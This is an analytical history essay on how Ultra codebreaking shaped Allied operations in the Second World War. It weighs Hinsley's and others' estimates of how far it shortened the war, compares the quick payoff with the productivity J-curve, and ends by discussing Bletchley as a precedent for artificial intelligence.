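Before the Normandy landings, the Allies knew that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the Caen area but not exactly where it was. Hinsley considers this the decisive reason they did not take Caen in the first two days. They also did not know that the 352nd Infantry Division was on the coast, where it held up the troops from Omaha and Gold beaches. These two gaps in intelligence give some idea of what might have happened if the Allies had been equally uncertain about the rest of the German armour.

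Ultra also let the Allies check whether their deception was working. They wanted the Germans to expect the main landing in the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France nearest to England, and to go on expecting it after the troops had landed in Normandy. British intelligence controlled the German agents in Britain and had them report army units that did not exist. When German headquarters radioed estimates of Allied strength that included these units, Bletchley could read the messages. The deception planners could then see which invented units the Germans had accepted as real and adjust the next reports accordingly.

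Campbell considers Ultra essential to this plan and points out that a large German army stayed north of the Seine for weeks after the landings, waiting for a second invasion. Agents and false signals carried out the deception, and the Germans already had good reason to expect an attack at the shortest crossing. But without the decrypts, the Allies would have had to guess whether the Germans still believed the story. They kept up the practice in France, where, according to NSA records, the American army groups kept maps of where the Germans believed Allied units were, to help plan further deceptions.

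The reinforcements of May had shown that the Germans were not completely fooled, and Allied intelligence was also incomplete. The Allies had no Ultra about the German army in the first 48 hours after the landings on 6 June. Bletchley had temporarily lost Rundstedt's Lorenz link and did not regularly read the new army Enigma keys until 17 June.

Air force keys filled part of the gap. On the morning of 10 June, decrypts gave the location of the headquarters assembling the German tanks for a counter-attack. Allied aircraft destroyed it later that day. Two days later a warning from the same keys helped the Americans drive off an attack near Carentan.

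### Mortain

The Americans broke out of Normandy at the end of July. Hitler ordered four armoured divisions to attack west through the town of Mortain to the coast at Avranches, about 30 kilometres away. If they had reached it, they would have cut the supply line of the American army advancing into France.

*ULTRA and the Allied Breakout in Normandy* reports that by this stage many signals left Bletchley for commanders within three or four hours of the original German message, and most of the others within ten or twelve. The military writer David Lippman writes that on 6 August the 2nd Panzer Division broke radio silence to ask for night fighters to support the attack, and another message gave 8.30 that evening as the time when an SS division would advance on Mortain. In his account, Bletchley warned General Omar Bradley, the American commander, who had a complete picture by four the next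 morning.

The attack had begun a few hours earlier. This timing makes it doubtful that Ultra allowed Bradley to place troops in strong positions beforehand, as some historians say. The division at Mortain had only recently taken over the high ground, and no one could have moved and dug in large reinforcements in one evening. Lippman also thinks the full picture made little difference. The warning may have helped the generals respond calmly and get aircraft ready, but the Germans failed mainly because the ground troops held out and Allied aircraft attacked the German tanks by day.

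### The Ardennes

On 16 December 1944 the Germans attacked through the Ardennes, a forested region of Belgium and Luxembourg, and surprised the Allied commanders. Only one American corps held the 70 to 90 miles of front there. The Allies lost about 70,000 men and were delayed by four to six weeks.

Those figures come from *The Ardennes Campaign* (Pogue, 1980). Pogue, an American army historian who interviewed the Allied intelligence chiefs after the war, explains that the Germans had imposed strict radio silence and told many of their own senior commanders very little until about a week beforehand. No decrypt gave both the date and the place of the attack.

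The Germans also sent misleading radio traffic. EUCMH's *German Deception Plan* (2025) describes how they secretly withdrew the Fifth Panzer Army's headquarters from the front to prepare for the offensive. The staff of the Fifteenth Army took its place under a false name and kept up the usual signals. The staff of the Twenty-Fifth Army then began calling itself the Fifteenth. Finally, the Germans invented a new Twenty-Fifth Army, whose radio traffic suggested that it was forming nearby for defence. Ultra did not protect Allied planners from being deceived in the Ardennes, although Campbell writes that it left them with nothing to fear from German deception.

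The Allies had plenty of other evidence. Pogue had an assistant collect the intelligence reports of every level of command from 1 September onwards, and he was astonished by how much prisoners, patrols, spies and air reconnaissance had revealed. Intelligence officers had explained each sign away. They assumed that new German units were replacing tired ones. They took orders to save petrol as proof of a shortage, but the Germans were storing it for the attack. They thought a new panzer army was a reserve against the Allies' next offensive.

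Pogue's assistant knew what had happened, and so what to look for. The reports must have seemed less clear at the time. But General George Patton, who commanded the American army to the south, took the signs seriously. Zabecki (2024), in *Patton at Bastogne*, says Patton had been collecting evidence since early November. About a week before the offensive, he ordered planning to meet a German attack in exactly the sector where it came.

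Most of the others believed that Germany was nearly beaten and that Ultra would have revealed anything serious. Montgomery's intelligence chief correctly wrote that if Hitler was in charge, the Allies should expect a surprise before Christmas. He then dismissed the idea because he thought the cautious Rundstedt was making the decisions. The intelligence chief of the American First Army, which the Germans attacked, disliked outside sources and gave his Ultra officer other duties. He later claimed to have predicted the attack, but he had mostly warned of one farther north, and he was in Paris when it began.

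Hinsley thinks the Allies might have avoided the setback if they had considered Ultra more carefully, whereas Pogue blames them for relying on it too much. Both can be right, because decrypts might have added to the evidence of a build-up without containing an order to attack, and officers waiting for such an order would have missed their importance. The radio silence was also a clue that something was happening.

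### Time, forces and belief

Campbell writes that even the best intelligence is useless unless it arrives in time and someone has the means to act on it. Arriving in time did not necessarily mean arriving early. The British had two weeks' notice on Crete and a month's at Gazala and lost both battles, while the Americans had a few hours' at Mortain and won. Information mattered when it was specific enough, and arrived soon enough, to change a decision the commander could still make.

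Having enough forces to act on a warning usually mattered more than how early it came. The clearest evidence comes from Malta, where Ultra intelligence increased in early 1942 while the British were losing their ability to attack the convoys.

The commander also had to believe what he read, even when it contradicted his expectations. After El Alamein, Montgomery had the intelligence and the forces, but still treated Rommel as more dangerous than the decrypts suggested. Before the Ardennes offensive, Allied generals trusted Ultra so much that they took the lack of a warning in the decrypts as evidence that no attack was coming.

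## Whether codebreaking shortened the war

Writers call Ultra "decisive" in three senses, and each needs its own kind of evidence. A decrypt was decisive in a battle if, without it, the same forces would have lost or never found the enemy. In March 1941 a few German and Italian decrypts gave the British fleet at Alexandria enough warning to catch and defeat the Italian fleet off Cape Matapan, in southern Greece. Hinsley points out that, without notice, ships could not have covered the 750 or 1,000 miles such operations involved.

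Intelligence can also decide a campaign without deciding any battle in it, as it may have done in late 1941 by keeping convoys away from U-boats. This is harder to show, because the losing side in a campaign has time to send reinforcements.

Hinsley argued that Ultra shortened the war by years but did not decide it, because Germany would have lost without it. He argued that Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra. The Soviet Union then survived the first German offensives without any, as far as he knew, and the United States joined the war in December 1941.

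Deutsch thought Ultra mattered earlier than that. A decrypt of 5 June 1940 gave R. V. Jones the clue that led him to Knickebein, a system of radio beams that guided German bombers, and Deutsch counted this among the basic contributions to victory in the Battle of Britain. But the Royal Air Force won the battle mainly by day, when the beams mattered less, so the example is weak evidence that Britain would have fallen without Ultra.

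### Hinsley's counterfactual

Hinsley made his argument in two lectures, in London in February 1992 and Cambridge in October 1993. He thought it reasonable to imagine the war without Ultra because the codebreakers had come close to failing.

Hinsley believed that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, if not the previous winter, and Malta would have fallen too. In his view, the Allies might still have landed in French North Africa that autumn, but they would have needed at least another year to drive out the Axis and reopen the Mediterranean. That delay would have prevented them from invading France in 1944.

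The Allies might instead have abandoned the Mediterranean and invaded France directly, as American planners had always preferred. Hinsley thought the U-boats would have prevented this. He cited a calculation that decrypts saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships, in late 1941, when Britain had few ships to spare and weak defences against submarines. The respite also gave Britain about a year to build up both before the U-boats returned to the convoy routes. Without Ultra, the Allies would eventually have built enough ships and sunk enough U-boats to win in the Atlantic, but not in time for a landing in 1944.

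An invasion in the spring of 1945 would have been harder than the real one. By then the Germans would have finished their coastal defences, would have had jet aircraft and new types of U-boat, and would have been bombarding Britain with flying bombs and rockets. The Allies succeeded only narrowly in 1944, even though they knew from Ultra where most of the German armour was. Hinsley doubted that they could have succeeded a year later without that knowledge, so he put the landings in 1946 at the earliest.

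| Event | What happened | Hinsley's estimate without Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| The Allies complete the conquest of North Africa | May 1943 | Summer 1944 or later |
| They land in Normandy | June 1944 | 1946 or later |
| Germany surrenders | May 1945 | Two, perhaps three, possibly four years later |

The last row comes from the end of the Cambridge lecture. Earlier in it, Hinsley said that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and "probably" four. If the Allies had landed in June 1946 and taken as long to win as they did, Germany would have surrendered in May 1947, two years later than it did. For the delay to reach four years, the campaign would have had to last almost three years instead of eleven months.

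Langhorne (2017) gives a lower range in *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, a memoir of Hinsley. He reports that Hinsley called Ultra a "war-shortener" rather than a "war winner", and thought that without it the war would certainly have lasted one year longer and might have lasted two. In this account, the U-boats would have caused serious shortages and added a year.

An article under Hinsley's name appeared in the journal *Cryptologia* in 1996. A letter to the journal, reproduced in *The German Enigma Cipher Machine*, explains that the article is his Cambridge talk, published without his knowledge, so it is not a further estimate. The letter also corrects Hinsley's claim that the British caught every German spy who arrived because they were reading the Enigma messages of the Abwehr, German military intelligence. Bletchley began to read those messages only in December 1941, more than a year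 after the Abwehr began sending agents. The mistake does not damage the main argument, but the figure of four years comes from the same talk, which was for a general audience.

### What the Allies might have done instead

Hinsley's argument depends on how well the Allies could have made up for the missing intelligence. In the second half of 1942, Bletchley could not read Shark and the Atlantic campaign went badly. Deutsch says that Eisenhower had to divert American bombers from Germany to submarine bases on the French coast. The Allies could therefore replace some intelligence with force, but this took forces away from other campaigns. Hinsley accepted that the Allies could have shortened the delay to the invasion by taking resources from the Pacific.

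This objection is weakest for 1941. Without decrypts, Britain could no longer have steered convoys around the U-boats, and it could not quickly have produced the escorts and aircraft to protect them. Auchinleck had even less time in the summer of 1942, when he had to stop Rommel within weeks.

The argument that other factors mattered more than Ultra is much stronger for 1943. Hinsley himself says that rerouting no longer worked by March, and that the Allied offensive that spring depended on better escorts, aircraft and radar, which Ultra made more effective. The Allies would probably have beaten the U-boats without Ultra, though later and with heavier losses.

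The shipping estimates also do not show that losing the decrypts would have delayed the invasion by two years. Adding the 350 ships saved in 1941 to the 421 that Oehlen estimates were saved in the period from December 1942 gives about 770. U-boats sank about 2,750 ships during the war, so without the decrypts they might have sunk 28 per cent more. That would have been a severe loss, but to establish the delay Hinsley would have needed to compare it with the ships the Allies were building and the number the invasion required, and he did not do this in either lecture.

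### The Soviet advance

If the Western Allies had not landed until 1946, the Soviet army might have defeated Germany first. It had won at Stalingrad and Kursk before the Normandy landings, and it took Berlin in 1945. Deutsch thought Russians would have some reason to resent the question of whether the Allies could have won without Ultra, and he limited his assessment to the Western share of the victory.

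In 1992, Hinsley asked whether the Soviets would have beaten Germany, lost to it or fought it to a stalemate, and said that not even counterfactual historians could answer. But his estimate depends on the answer, because the war would have ended as soon as either front collapsed. A delay of two years or more assumes that the Soviets would not have won in the meantime.

The Soviets would certainly have had a harder time if the Allies had posed less of a threat in France and Italy, because Hitler could have moved some of his troops there east. By Hinsley's account, the Italian campaign alone tied down a million experienced German troops, and the threat of invasion kept many more in France.

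Without Ultra, the Soviets would also have lost the intelligence that the British passed to them from it. Hinsley says the British began sending disguised summaries a week after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and passed on the main facts before the battle of Kursk. Around the time of Kursk, a Soviet agent at Bletchley was also supplying the decrypts themselves. It is uncertain how much this helped, because the Soviets also had good air reconnaissance and many spies behind the German lines. Deutsch, writing in 1978 with little information about what the British had sent, guessed that it did the Soviets little good, since Stalin had dismissed warnings of the German attack in 1941.

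A slower Soviet victory therefore seems at least as likely as a stalemate lasting until 1947. In that case, Ultra may have changed how far west the Soviet army got more than it changed the date of the German surrender.

### The atomic bomb

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan on 6 and 9 August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. If Ultra shortened the war by more than three months, without it Germany would still have been fighting when the bombs were ready.

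Someone in the Cambridge audience asked Hinsley about the atomic bomb. He replied that proper counterfactual history could not really take the bomb into account, but that in his scenario the chances of the Allies dropping it on Germany were "quite high". He thought that would have been easier to justify, in some respects, than dropping it on Japan, which was already close to defeat.

There is some evidence that President Roosevelt would have ordered a nuclear attack on Germany. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, met him on 30 December 1944, during the Ardennes offensive. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Groves said years later that Roosevelt had been "perfectly prepared" to order one. Groves recalled advising against it, because the Americans had no B-29 bombers in Europe and German air defences were strong.

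Other evidence points towards Japan. In May 1943 Groves and his colleagues favoured a Japanese naval base as the first target, partly because they thought the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani quotes a later memo in which Groves wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan". But Germany was about to collapse when Groves wrote it, so the memo is weak evidence of what the Americans would have done otherwise.

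Nobody knows whether one or two atomic bombs would have made Hitler's government surrender, since it had already fought on through the destruction of many German cities. But Hinsley had no good reason to leave the bomb out of his account of a war without Ultra. The Americans were building it whether or not Bletchley could read Enigma, so it belongs there as much as the V-weapons and jet aircraft that he did include.

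The two-year figure therefore holds only if the Western Allies could not have invaded before 1946, the Soviets would not have won by then, and the bomb would not have ended the war either. If each condition has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 34 per cent. The percentages are only illustrative, but they show how quickly confidence falls when an estimate depends on several uncertain conditions.

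Hinsley's range is better as an estimate of how much later British and American armies would have reached Germany without codebreaking. For the war as a whole, a saving of a few months to about a year is easier to defend than one of four years.

### If neither side had broken ciphers

Hinsley imagined the war without Ultra but with German and Italian codebreaking still in place. He named only two important Axis successes, against the Allied convoy cipher and the American attaché's cipher in Cairo, and thought the Germans were otherwise completely outclassed. John Ferris, who wrote an authorised history of GCHQ, disagrees about the early years. The BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* reports his finding that Germany had the advantage then because Britain protected its own communications badly.

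Hinsley's approach is right for measuring what Bletchley was worth to Britain, because closing Bletchley would not have stopped the Germans from reading Allied messages. But measuring how much codebreaking in general affected the length of the war requires removing it from both sides, and the effect then looks smaller. Rommel won at Gazala while he was still receiving the Cairo cables, and without them he might never have threatened Cairo seriously enough for Ultra to save it. In the Atlantic, the US Navy estimated that German decrypts led to the loss of about 100 Allied ships, which offsets part of what the Allies gained.

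U-boat decrypts also showed the Allies that the Germans were reading their convoy cipher. Without Ultra, the Allies might have kept using that cipher well after June 1943, and the B-Dienst would have done even more damage.

### Praise, doubts and public memory

Eisenhower wrote to Menzies in July 1945 that the intelligence had saved thousands of British and American lives and helped to speed the German surrender. His letter supports the claim that Ultra shortened the war, but not the claim that it won the war. Winterbotham reported that Eisenhower had also called Ultra "decisive", but a CIA review of Winterbotham's book describes the author's recollections as "at best incomplete". In a popular story, Churchill told King George VI that Britain had won the war thanks to Ultra. Even if he said this, he was praising the codebreakers and had not worked out how the war would have gone without them.

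Ferris is more sceptical. He told CNN, in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline, that Bletchley probably made victory easier and brought it forward by several months, and that any larger claim was "unrealistic". As GCHQ's authorised historian, he had extensive access to its files and little to gain from playing down its greatest success. But he did not explain in the interview how he arrived at several months, so his figure is no better supported than Hinsley's. The military historian John Keegan likewise held that intelligence helps to win wars only when there is enough force to act on it.

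Deutsch quotes Jürgen Rohwer, who thought highly of Ultra's effect in the Atlantic but asked why the war lasted so long if the Allies knew everything in advance. Deutsch answered that Ultra wore down German strength gradually. He also thought it educated Allied commanders, who would have learned a great deal about their opponents even from messages that arrived months late. Such a benefit could be real but impossible to measure, because it cannot be traced to any one decision.

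The public has been less cautious. Haigh and Priestley (2020) argue in *Contextualizing Colossus* that the British have gradually shifted credit for victory from battlefields, factories and alliances to Bletchley Park. They link this shift to growing distrust of institutions, military commanders and state planning. Their main example is the film *The Imitation Game* (2014), in which five codebreakers secretly run the Battle of the Atlantic from their machine room. They also reject the story that Flowers built the first Colossus at his own expense, without the support or knowledge of Bletchley's managers.

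Ferris similarly criticises what he calls the "cult of Bletchley". According to The National's *Bletchley Park's contribution to Britain's Second World War effort overstated*, he thinks this cult helped to save GCHQ when the agency's future was in doubt. Even the official history has been misrepresented. The BBC attributes to it the view that the outcome of the war would have been uncertain without Bletchley, but Hinsley, its chief author, told both his audiences that the Allies would still have won.

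## Why the payoff came quickly, and what had been built beforehand

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a delay before productivity rises is normal for general purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy and keep improving. Firms have to train staff, redesign their work and develop new products before they benefit much. Manufacturers took about a generation to work out new factory layouts for electricity. By that standard, Bletchley's decrypts produced military benefits very quickly, either because codebreaking needed little preparation or because people had already done much of it.

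### The accounting behind the J-curve

Statisticians estimate productivity by comparing a firm's output with the labour and capital it uses. They count a new machine as an investment but mostly miss the time staff spend learning to use it. That time could have gone into making goods. It creates a useful asset that seldom appears in the accounts.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It adopts a new technology, and for two years ten of the workers redesign procedures and train the others. The remaining ninety make 90 units a year. The firm is also creating a hidden asset at a cost of 10 units a year, so in those years:

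measured productivity ÷ true productivity = 90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 0.9

In the third year all 100 workers go back to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity has fallen from 100 to 90 and then risen to 120, roughly in the shape of a J. The 90 was too low because it left out the hidden asset. The 120 overstates the technology's benefit because part of the rise is a return on two years of earlier work. If a fair return on that work is 4 units a year, the true productivity gain is 16 units.

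Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the size of such hidden assets from share prices. They find that each dollar of a firm's accumulated research spending is associated with roughly two to three dollars of its market value, and they attribute the excess to unrecorded assets and the cost of installing new capital. The method works only if investors value firms about correctly. After adjusting for hidden assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put American productivity 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017.

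Nobody measured productivity at Bletchley this way, so the J-curve can only be an analogy. GC&CS did build hidden assets, such as card indexes and trained staff, but the cost was too small to cause a visible dip in the British war effort. The twelve bombes in use in March 1942 had cost about as much as ten Spitfires. A J-curve at Bletchley would instead appear as a period when the staff were reading messages but nothing changed at the front. The model predicts that if codebreaking needed no complementary investment, its effects would have appeared at once.

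### From first break to first effect

| Traffic | First break | Regular reading | First clear effect | Delay after regular reading began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main air force key (Red) | January 1940 | From May 1940 | March and April 1941: Matapan and the retreat in Greece | 10 to 11 months |
| Naval key used by U-boats | May 1940 | From June 1941 | July 1941: sinkings fall | About a month |
| Shark | December 1942 | From December 1942 | January 1943: convoys avoid the patrol lines | A few weeks |
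| Lorenz | Autumn 1941 | July to October 1942, then from May 1943 | July to September 1943: landings in Sicily and Italy | About a year from the first period, or one to four months from the second |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. Gilbert (2013) gives 22 May 1940 for the break into Red, the air force's most-used key, but that was when Bletchley got back into it after the Germans changed their procedure. Erskine gives 11 May 1940 for the first naval break and 1 June 1941 for the start of regular reading. The dates of first effect are matters of judgement. Oehlen sees little change in sinkings in 1941. Hinsley says the Lorenz decrypts improved knowledge of German intentions before the Italian landings, but he does not credit them with deciding a particular operation.

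The clearest delay was with the air force key, which Bletchley read regularly for ten months before it helped a British commander much. Even then its value was limited. Hinsley notes that Ultra did nothing to prevent Rommel's first offensive in the spring of 1941, or the failure of the two British attempts to drive him back that May and June. In 1940 the British still lacked secure procedures and expertise, and their army had few chances to use what Bletchley was reading because it did not fight the Germans on land between the fall of France and early 1941.

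The unused decrypts still had some value. The Allies planned the November 1942 landings in north-west Africa without Ultra, and they sent far too large a force to Morocco and badly underestimated how many troops Germany might send to Tunisia. When they planned the landings in Sicily and Italy the following year, they had an accurate picture of the German forces. Hinsley attributes this partly to a growing volume of messages and partly to the knowledge Bletchley had built up about the German air force since the spring of 1940, the navy since the summer of 1941 and the army since that autumn. Some of the work of 1940 therefore proved useful three years later, much as the J-curve would predict.

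### Which date to start from

The battle of Matapan took place ten months after Bletchley began reading Red regularly, twenty months after the Poles explained their methods to the British, and more than eight years after Rejewski worked out the rotor wiring. How quickly the payoff came depends on which of these starting points is used.

A government estimating how long it takes to turn a new idea into a military advantage should count from 1932. The eight years from then to 1940 include the Polish work on finding daily keys, without which the British would have started much later. But the Poles kept their success to themselves for more than six of those years, so the technical work could have taken less time.

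Poland's experience suggests that a lead in codebreaking is not enough without strong forces. Poland had a years-long head start in reading Enigma but still could not stop the German invasion. The test is imperfect, because by 1939 the Poles could no longer read most of the traffic. But even complete decrypts probably would not have made up for Germany's greater strength.

The shorter intervals are more useful to a government that already has a lead, because they measure how long it took to use messages Bletchley could already read. That delay was ten months for the air force key and a month or less for U-boat traffic. Bletchley was already producing decrypts in both cases, so its work does not explain the difference. Unlike the army and air force, the Admiralty had a staff ready to use the decrypts.

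### June 1941 and December 1942

Bletchley broke into the U-boats' traffic twice, and its organisation changed a great deal in between. In June 1941 Hut 8 was inexperienced, had few bombes and depended on captured keys. It struggled when the Germans changed the bigram tables at the end of November. Erskine reports that in early December GC&CS had to put all its available bombes onto the naval key for a single day. Four of its sixteen machines were out of order. Hut 8 could not resume Banburismus until January 1942, after it received captured copies of the new tables.

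Hut 8 broke Shark in December 1942, 19 days after receiving the code books from U-559, even though it had no captured Shark keys. By then GC&CS had about 49 bombes, and Hut 10 had been reading the German weather cipher since February 1941. Hut 8 also recovered quickly when the weather book changed in March 1943.

This is good evidence that trained staff and spare machines made the codebreaking faster and more resilient. Captures mattered in both periods, but in 1942 Hut 8 achieved more from a less convenient capture.

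The operational results are much harder to compare. Sinkings fell by 57 per cent in the second half of 1941, on Hinsley's averages, while Oehlen's comparison with Italian and Japanese submarines suggests a fall of about 32 per cent after December 1942. Taken at face value, the less experienced organisation had the larger effect. Several other things differed between the two periods:

- Germany moved a third of its operational U-boats to the Mediterranean in late 1941. If sinkings had fallen in proportion, they would have dropped from 282,000 tons a month to 188,000. The actual figure was 120,000, so the move could account for more than half of the fall.
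- In early 1943 far more U-boats were at sea, the B-Dienst was reading many Allied convoy orders, and winter weather hid some convoys.

The Admiralty had less to learn than the codebreakers. In October 1941 it diverted convoy SC 48 within five hours of the first translations, so its period of learning lasted a few months at most. We cannot tell from comparing the two openings how much the later training added at sea.

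To use decrypts to send a convoy around a patrol line, the Admiralty needed a plot of the U-boats and a radio link to the convoy. It had both in June 1941, and sinkings fell within about a month. Using decrypts in an offensive against the U-boats required much more. That offensive came in spring 1943, almost two years after codebreakers began reading the U-boats' signals regularly. Hinsley says it would have been impossible without aircraft to cover the middle of the Atlantic, better radar, direction-finders on the escorts and groups of ships with their own aircraft carriers.

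The Shark blackout accounted for ten months of that gap, and the British also avoided some attacks to protect their source. Even without these delays, the Allies could not have mounted the offensive much earlier, because they lacked the equipment.

### What Britain already had

History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra* attributes Britain's codebreaking success partly to the single agency it already had and partly to the people, methods and machines it added during the war. The rest of the work shows the same mixture of old and new.

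| Task | In place when Bletchley began reading Enigma | Built during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting messages | A radio interception service | Hundreds more receivers and thousands more operators |
| Breaking ciphers | A single codebreaking agency and the Polish results | Bombes, Banburismus, Colossus and a staff of thousands |
| Explaining messages | Linguists and service intelligence officers | Hut 3's reporting system and the card indexes |
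| Using them at sea | Convoys, the OIC and its U-boat plot | Closer links between Bletchley, London and Washington |
| Using them on land | Field headquarters with intelligence staffs | Special Liaison Units, rules on cover and officers trained to use Ultra |
| Acting on them | Warships, aircraft and an army | Long-range aircraft, escort carriers and better radar |

The inherited items were expensive and slow to create. The Admiralty began planning the OIC in 1937 because of what had gone wrong at Jutland in 1916. The convoy system also drew on experience from the First World War. The new items in the table were mostly cheaper, apart from the ships and aircraft in the last row. Several took only months to set up once someone had seen the need.

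Commanders' trust took longer to build. According to Defense.info's *The Secrets of Station X*, Ultra proved itself to the armed forces in the North African campaign of 1942, although the navy and air force had already benefited from it. Some ministers had doubts too. The military historian Max Hastings mentions that Lord Beaverbrook, a member of Churchill's war cabinet, worried that the Germans could send false messages in a cipher they knew the British were reading. The concern was reasonable, and only experience could show that the Germans were not doing so.

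The US Navy entered the war without this groundwork. In early 1942 it had neither an equivalent of the British Operational Intelligence Centre (OIC) nor coastal convoys, and it made little use of British warnings. By the summer of 1943 it was using decrypts to direct carrier groups against U-boats. The change took about eighteen months, even though the Americans could copy British methods and had far more money. The comparison is imperfect because the two navies faced different conditions: the U-boats had just found an American coast full of unprotected ships.

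### Three explanations for the speed

Bletchley may have paid off quickly because it did one narrow job. The Admiralty already decided every day where to send its convoys, and decrypts gave it better information for that decision. A factory owner who installs electric motors, by contrast, has to work out how to use them and may have to rebuild the factory. The codebreakers could also tell at once whether they had succeeded, because the right settings produced German text. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would not expect a large J-curve here, because their theory concerns technologies that transform how people work, and they think standard accounting handles smaller improvements well enough.

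The narrowness of the task must have helped, but it cannot explain why the delays varied. Reading Red was as narrow a job as reading the U-boat key, yet it took ten times as long to have an effect.

The inherited organisation fits the pattern better. Decrypts were useful soonest at sea, where the OIC was already in place to receive them. They took longer to help the army and air force, which had to develop new ways of receiving and interpreting them. A similar delay occurred in the Middle East in the summer of 1942, when the British lost Tobruk while the commands there were still learning to handle a much better supply of decrypts.

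The experience of the B-Dienst, the German navy's codebreaking service, also supports this explanation. It sent decrypted convoy orders to Dönitz's headquarters, which already had central control of the U-boat fleet and could move a patrol line within hours. The Germans had no equivalent of Bletchley's bombes for this work, but they too gained a quick military benefit, until the Allies changed the cipher.

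Wartime powers are the third possible explanation. The government could direct scientists, service personnel and factories to the work without waiting for a market to reward it, and it paid for the first bombes within weeks of the outbreak of war. But Churchill's order to give Bletchley whatever it needed came in October 1941, months after sinkings had fallen, and most of the growth in staff and machines came later still. Wartime powers therefore explain the speed of the first results less well than they explain how Britain sustained and extended them, for example by building enough bombes to cope with the loss of Banburismus and by working on dozens of keys at once. Germany had similar powers and did not build a comparable organisation, so the powers were not sufficient by themselves.

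### The target and the attacker

All three explanations concentrate on the British side. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2024), in *Abducted by hackers*, gives equal weight to the Germans and identifies four conditions for Bletchley's success. German radio networks gave the British messages to intercept, and weaknesses in German practice made them readable. Britain invested in a large organisation to exploit them, and its people were discreet enough to avoid losing the source.

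Lindsay develops this into a general theory in *Age of Deception* (2025), in which intelligence performance depends on how exposed the target is and how well the attacker is organised. Lindsay uses Bletchley as an example of persistent access, which a capable and discreet attacker can gain against an exposed target. A capable attacker that is noisy or depends on others may get in and then lose control of the operation. If the target is well protected and the attacker is weak, the operation is not feasible.

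Unlike the J-curve, the theory accounts for changes in the target. A firm that trains its staff can normally expect to benefit for some time, but Bletchley could lose part of its investment overnight if the Germans changed a rotor or a code book. During 1942 GC&CS roughly doubled its staff and quadrupled its bombes, yet it could not read Shark for most of that year because the Germans had strengthened the cipher. It could also learn little about the German army in France until the Germans there began using radio in early 1944.

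But the theory explains access to information better than it explains how quickly that information changes a battle. It also draws on Bletchley itself, through a method Lindsay calls abduction (reasoning back from a case to a theory that would explain it), so its fit with Bletchley is not an independent test. In *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Jason Healey (2026) finds the theory persuasive for the sophisticated state operations in the book, but objects that its four main cases, one of them from before the internet, are too few to support Lindsay's broader claims about cybersecurity.

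Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, sets out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). The theory holds that adopting a military innovation depends on its financial cost and on how far a force has to change its recruitment, training and ways of fighting. The financial side includes whether the equipment is purely military or also has commercial uses. Rich countries can meet a high financial cost, but money does not necessarily make an old and successful organisation willing to change.

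Using decrypts cost little money by military standards, so on Horowitz's theory the organisational change required should have mattered more. That fits the order in which the British services benefited. The navy could add decrypts to its existing plot, while the army had to let a few outsiders with secret messages influence its commanders. The theory applies only partly here, because Horowitz was mainly explaining how innovations spread after other countries have seen them work. The Germans could not copy Bletchley's organisation while they did not know what it had achieved.

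### A short J-curve, or none

The quick payoff in the Atlantic is consistent with the J-curve. The theory predicts a delay while people build the complements, and in June 1941 the Admiralty already had most of the ones it needed for rerouting convoys. It had made that investment earlier and for other reasons, so measuring the delay from the decrypts leaves it out. The air force key had a short, steep J-curve, with ten months of little effect followed by useful results in the Mediterranean. The offensive against the U-boats had a longer one.

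The theory could become impossible to disprove, because almost any fast payoff can be attributed to some earlier investment. A fast payoff without the complements would count against it. In the three cases where the user clearly lacked them (the British army and air force in 1940, the US Navy in early 1942 and the Middle East commands that summer), good intelligence arrived but the results came late. Each delay has another possible explanation, such as a lack of opportunities in 1940 or the strength of Rommel's army in 1942, but together the cases make it more likely that the missing organisation caused at least part of the delay.

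## The case as a precedent for AI

Decrypts of U-boat traffic helped the Admiralty within weeks of becoming regular, while decrypts of air force traffic took most of a year to help a British commander. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite Bletchley to show that a technical lead can quickly change a contest between states, or that machines achieve little without the right organisation around them. The wartime record gives some support to both lessons. How well they apply to AI depends on what the AI is used for, and the closest match is the narrow task of finding flaws in software.

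### Who draws the comparison

Laird (2026) compares Bletchley Park with AI at length in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*. He argues that the Allies won the cipher contest because their machines, staff and procedures reinforced one another, not because they had the best single machine. He therefore wants defence planners to judge AI by how it performs inside a working organisation rather than by its test scores. He expects opponents to respond by probing models for weaknesses, attacking their data and deceiving automated sensors. He also warns against concluding from Bletchley that one secret capability can win a war.

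The contrast between the Admiralty and the other services supports his main point, but his picture of the cipher war as a continuous exchange of moves needs qualifying. The Germans kept strengthening Enigma, but mostly as a general precaution or to guard against traitors, because they did not believe anyone was regularly reading it. A country that knows its rival is ahead in AI can prepare for the actual threat, so its countermeasures should come sooner than Germany's did.

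Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, used Bletchley's history to call for preparation. In the agency's first annual lecture, given at Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, she warned of "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead" in technology and data, and called China a "tech superpower". ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) includes the full text. She cited Alastair Denniston, who in January 1939 asked the head of Newnham, a women's college at Cambridge, to identify its best talent. The example suits her argument because Denniston was recruiting more than a year before Bletchley could regularly read an Enigma key. But she was also urging businesses to take cyber security more seriously, and she did not estimate how fast the window was closing.

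Lindsay makes a narrower comparison, with hacking rather than AI in general. His book on cybersecurity uses Bletchley as its case of espionage, alongside chapters on sabotage, subversion and Chinese cyber power. He thinks success in such operations depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context. He also rejects the common belief that attackers in cyberspace simply have the upper hand, because complex systems give an intruder more chances both to deceive and to be deceived. On this view, a better hacking tool would most help a state that already had a disciplined agency to use it and a careless opponent.

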